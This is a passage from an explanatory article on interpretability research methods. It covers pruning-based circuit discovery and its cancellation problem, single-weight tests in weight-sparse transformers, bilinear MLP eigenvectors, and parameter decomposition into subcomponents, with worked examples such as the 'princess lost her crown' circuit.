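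One commenter on the replication thought the evidence that nodes change roles was clear, but was surprised by the result for zero ablation because they had generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits. Another, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen the same problem there and suspected that it also affects recent circuits made of neurons, but had not checked. In a large graph, pruning can remove nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose nodes A, B and C add 1, 4 and −4 to the right answer's lead. Removing both B and C leaves the lead at 1, so A looks like the whole circuit, even though removing only B would change the lead to −3.

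The commenter would fix this by letting an adversary remove whichever combination of discarded nodes does the most damage. In this example it would remove B and leave C, so a circuit made of A alone would fail. The adversary needs some limits, because it could also break a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

### Testing one weight at a time

Pruning isn't the only way to test whether sparse weights are interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single MLP weights from otherwise intact models and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a number from 200 to 299". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

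recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies cuts that increase to 0.002. The recovery is then 80%. If restoring the weight everywhere else also helps substantially, the rule has missed some of the places where the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the tokens.

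On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on stories reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, and the evidence doesn't depend on pruning. But most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still failed, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight computes.

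### Removing the activation function

OpenAI's sparse models keep the activation function and remove most of the weights. A bilinear MLP keeps all its weights and has no activation function. Its hidden layer, as given in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), is

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The weights therefore give a fixed coefficient for every pair of inputs. For any one output direction, we can collect these coefficients into a symmetric matrix Q and split it into its eigenvectors:

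output = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (q_i · x)²

Each eigenvector q_i is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue λ_i determines how strongly that direction raises or lowers the output. For example, the product x₁x₂ is the logical AND of two features that are either 0 or 1. It splits into two terms:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

With 768 input dimensions, Q has almost 300,000 distinct entries but at most 768 eigenvectors, which a researcher can rank by the size of their eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues found that a few interpretable eigenvectors captured much of the structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They calculated the eigenvectors from the weights alone, without choosing any prompts. Bilinear layers also performed competitively with ordinary ones.

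This comes close to the input-invariant account that Dunefsky and colleagues wanted, but only for one layer at a time. A second bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of the first, so the second layer's output can depend on products of four inputs, and one matrix can no longer describe the path. Researchers also have to train the model with bilinear layers from the start or find a way to convert an existing model.

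### Splitting trained weights into parts

Parameter decomposition works on an existing model. Two versions from 2025, by Braun and colleagues and by Bushnaq and colleagues, were tested mainly on toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

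W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g_c from 0 to 1. The method then tests weakened versions of the matrix:

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

The subcomponent has to stay at full strength if g_c is 1, but the method can set its strength m_c to anything from 0 to 1 if g_c is 0. Training pushes g_c towards 0 while requiring the model's predictions to stay the same, both for random strengths and for strengths that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. This applies the remedy suggested for pruning while the method is still learning the subcomponents.

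The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which 205 were necessary at a typical token. Giving the method eight times the capacity hardly changed the number it used, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This suggests that the subcomponents depend less than transcoder features do on an arbitrary choice of size.

The replacement is far from exact. With only the necessary subcomponents, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A stronger adversary could still change the predictions drastically.

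The prompt "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the choice of test affects the size of a circuit. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the subcomponents for this prediction in two ways:

| Pruning method | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" using only these | Probability under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything else at once | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
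| Include adversarial ablations | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two sensible paths. One carries the princess's gender to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But the full model contains other paths that favour different words, and the six can't suppress them. Ordinary pruning removes those paths, so the small circuit predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does.

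The larger circuit is more faithful but much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150 of its parts. They also don't know how resistant to an adversary a circuit should be. An adversary with enough freedom can combine tiny effects that would never matter together in practice.

The original difficulty with MLP layers also remains, because an activation function separates the subcomponents that write into a layer's neurons from those that read from them. The edges in these graphs are therefore gradient attributions for one prompt. As a first step towards a general account, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often pairs of subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs seldom did, but a few subcomponents interacted with almost all the others. The researchers call this measure crude, and it doesn't show how much the interactions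 affect the model's output.
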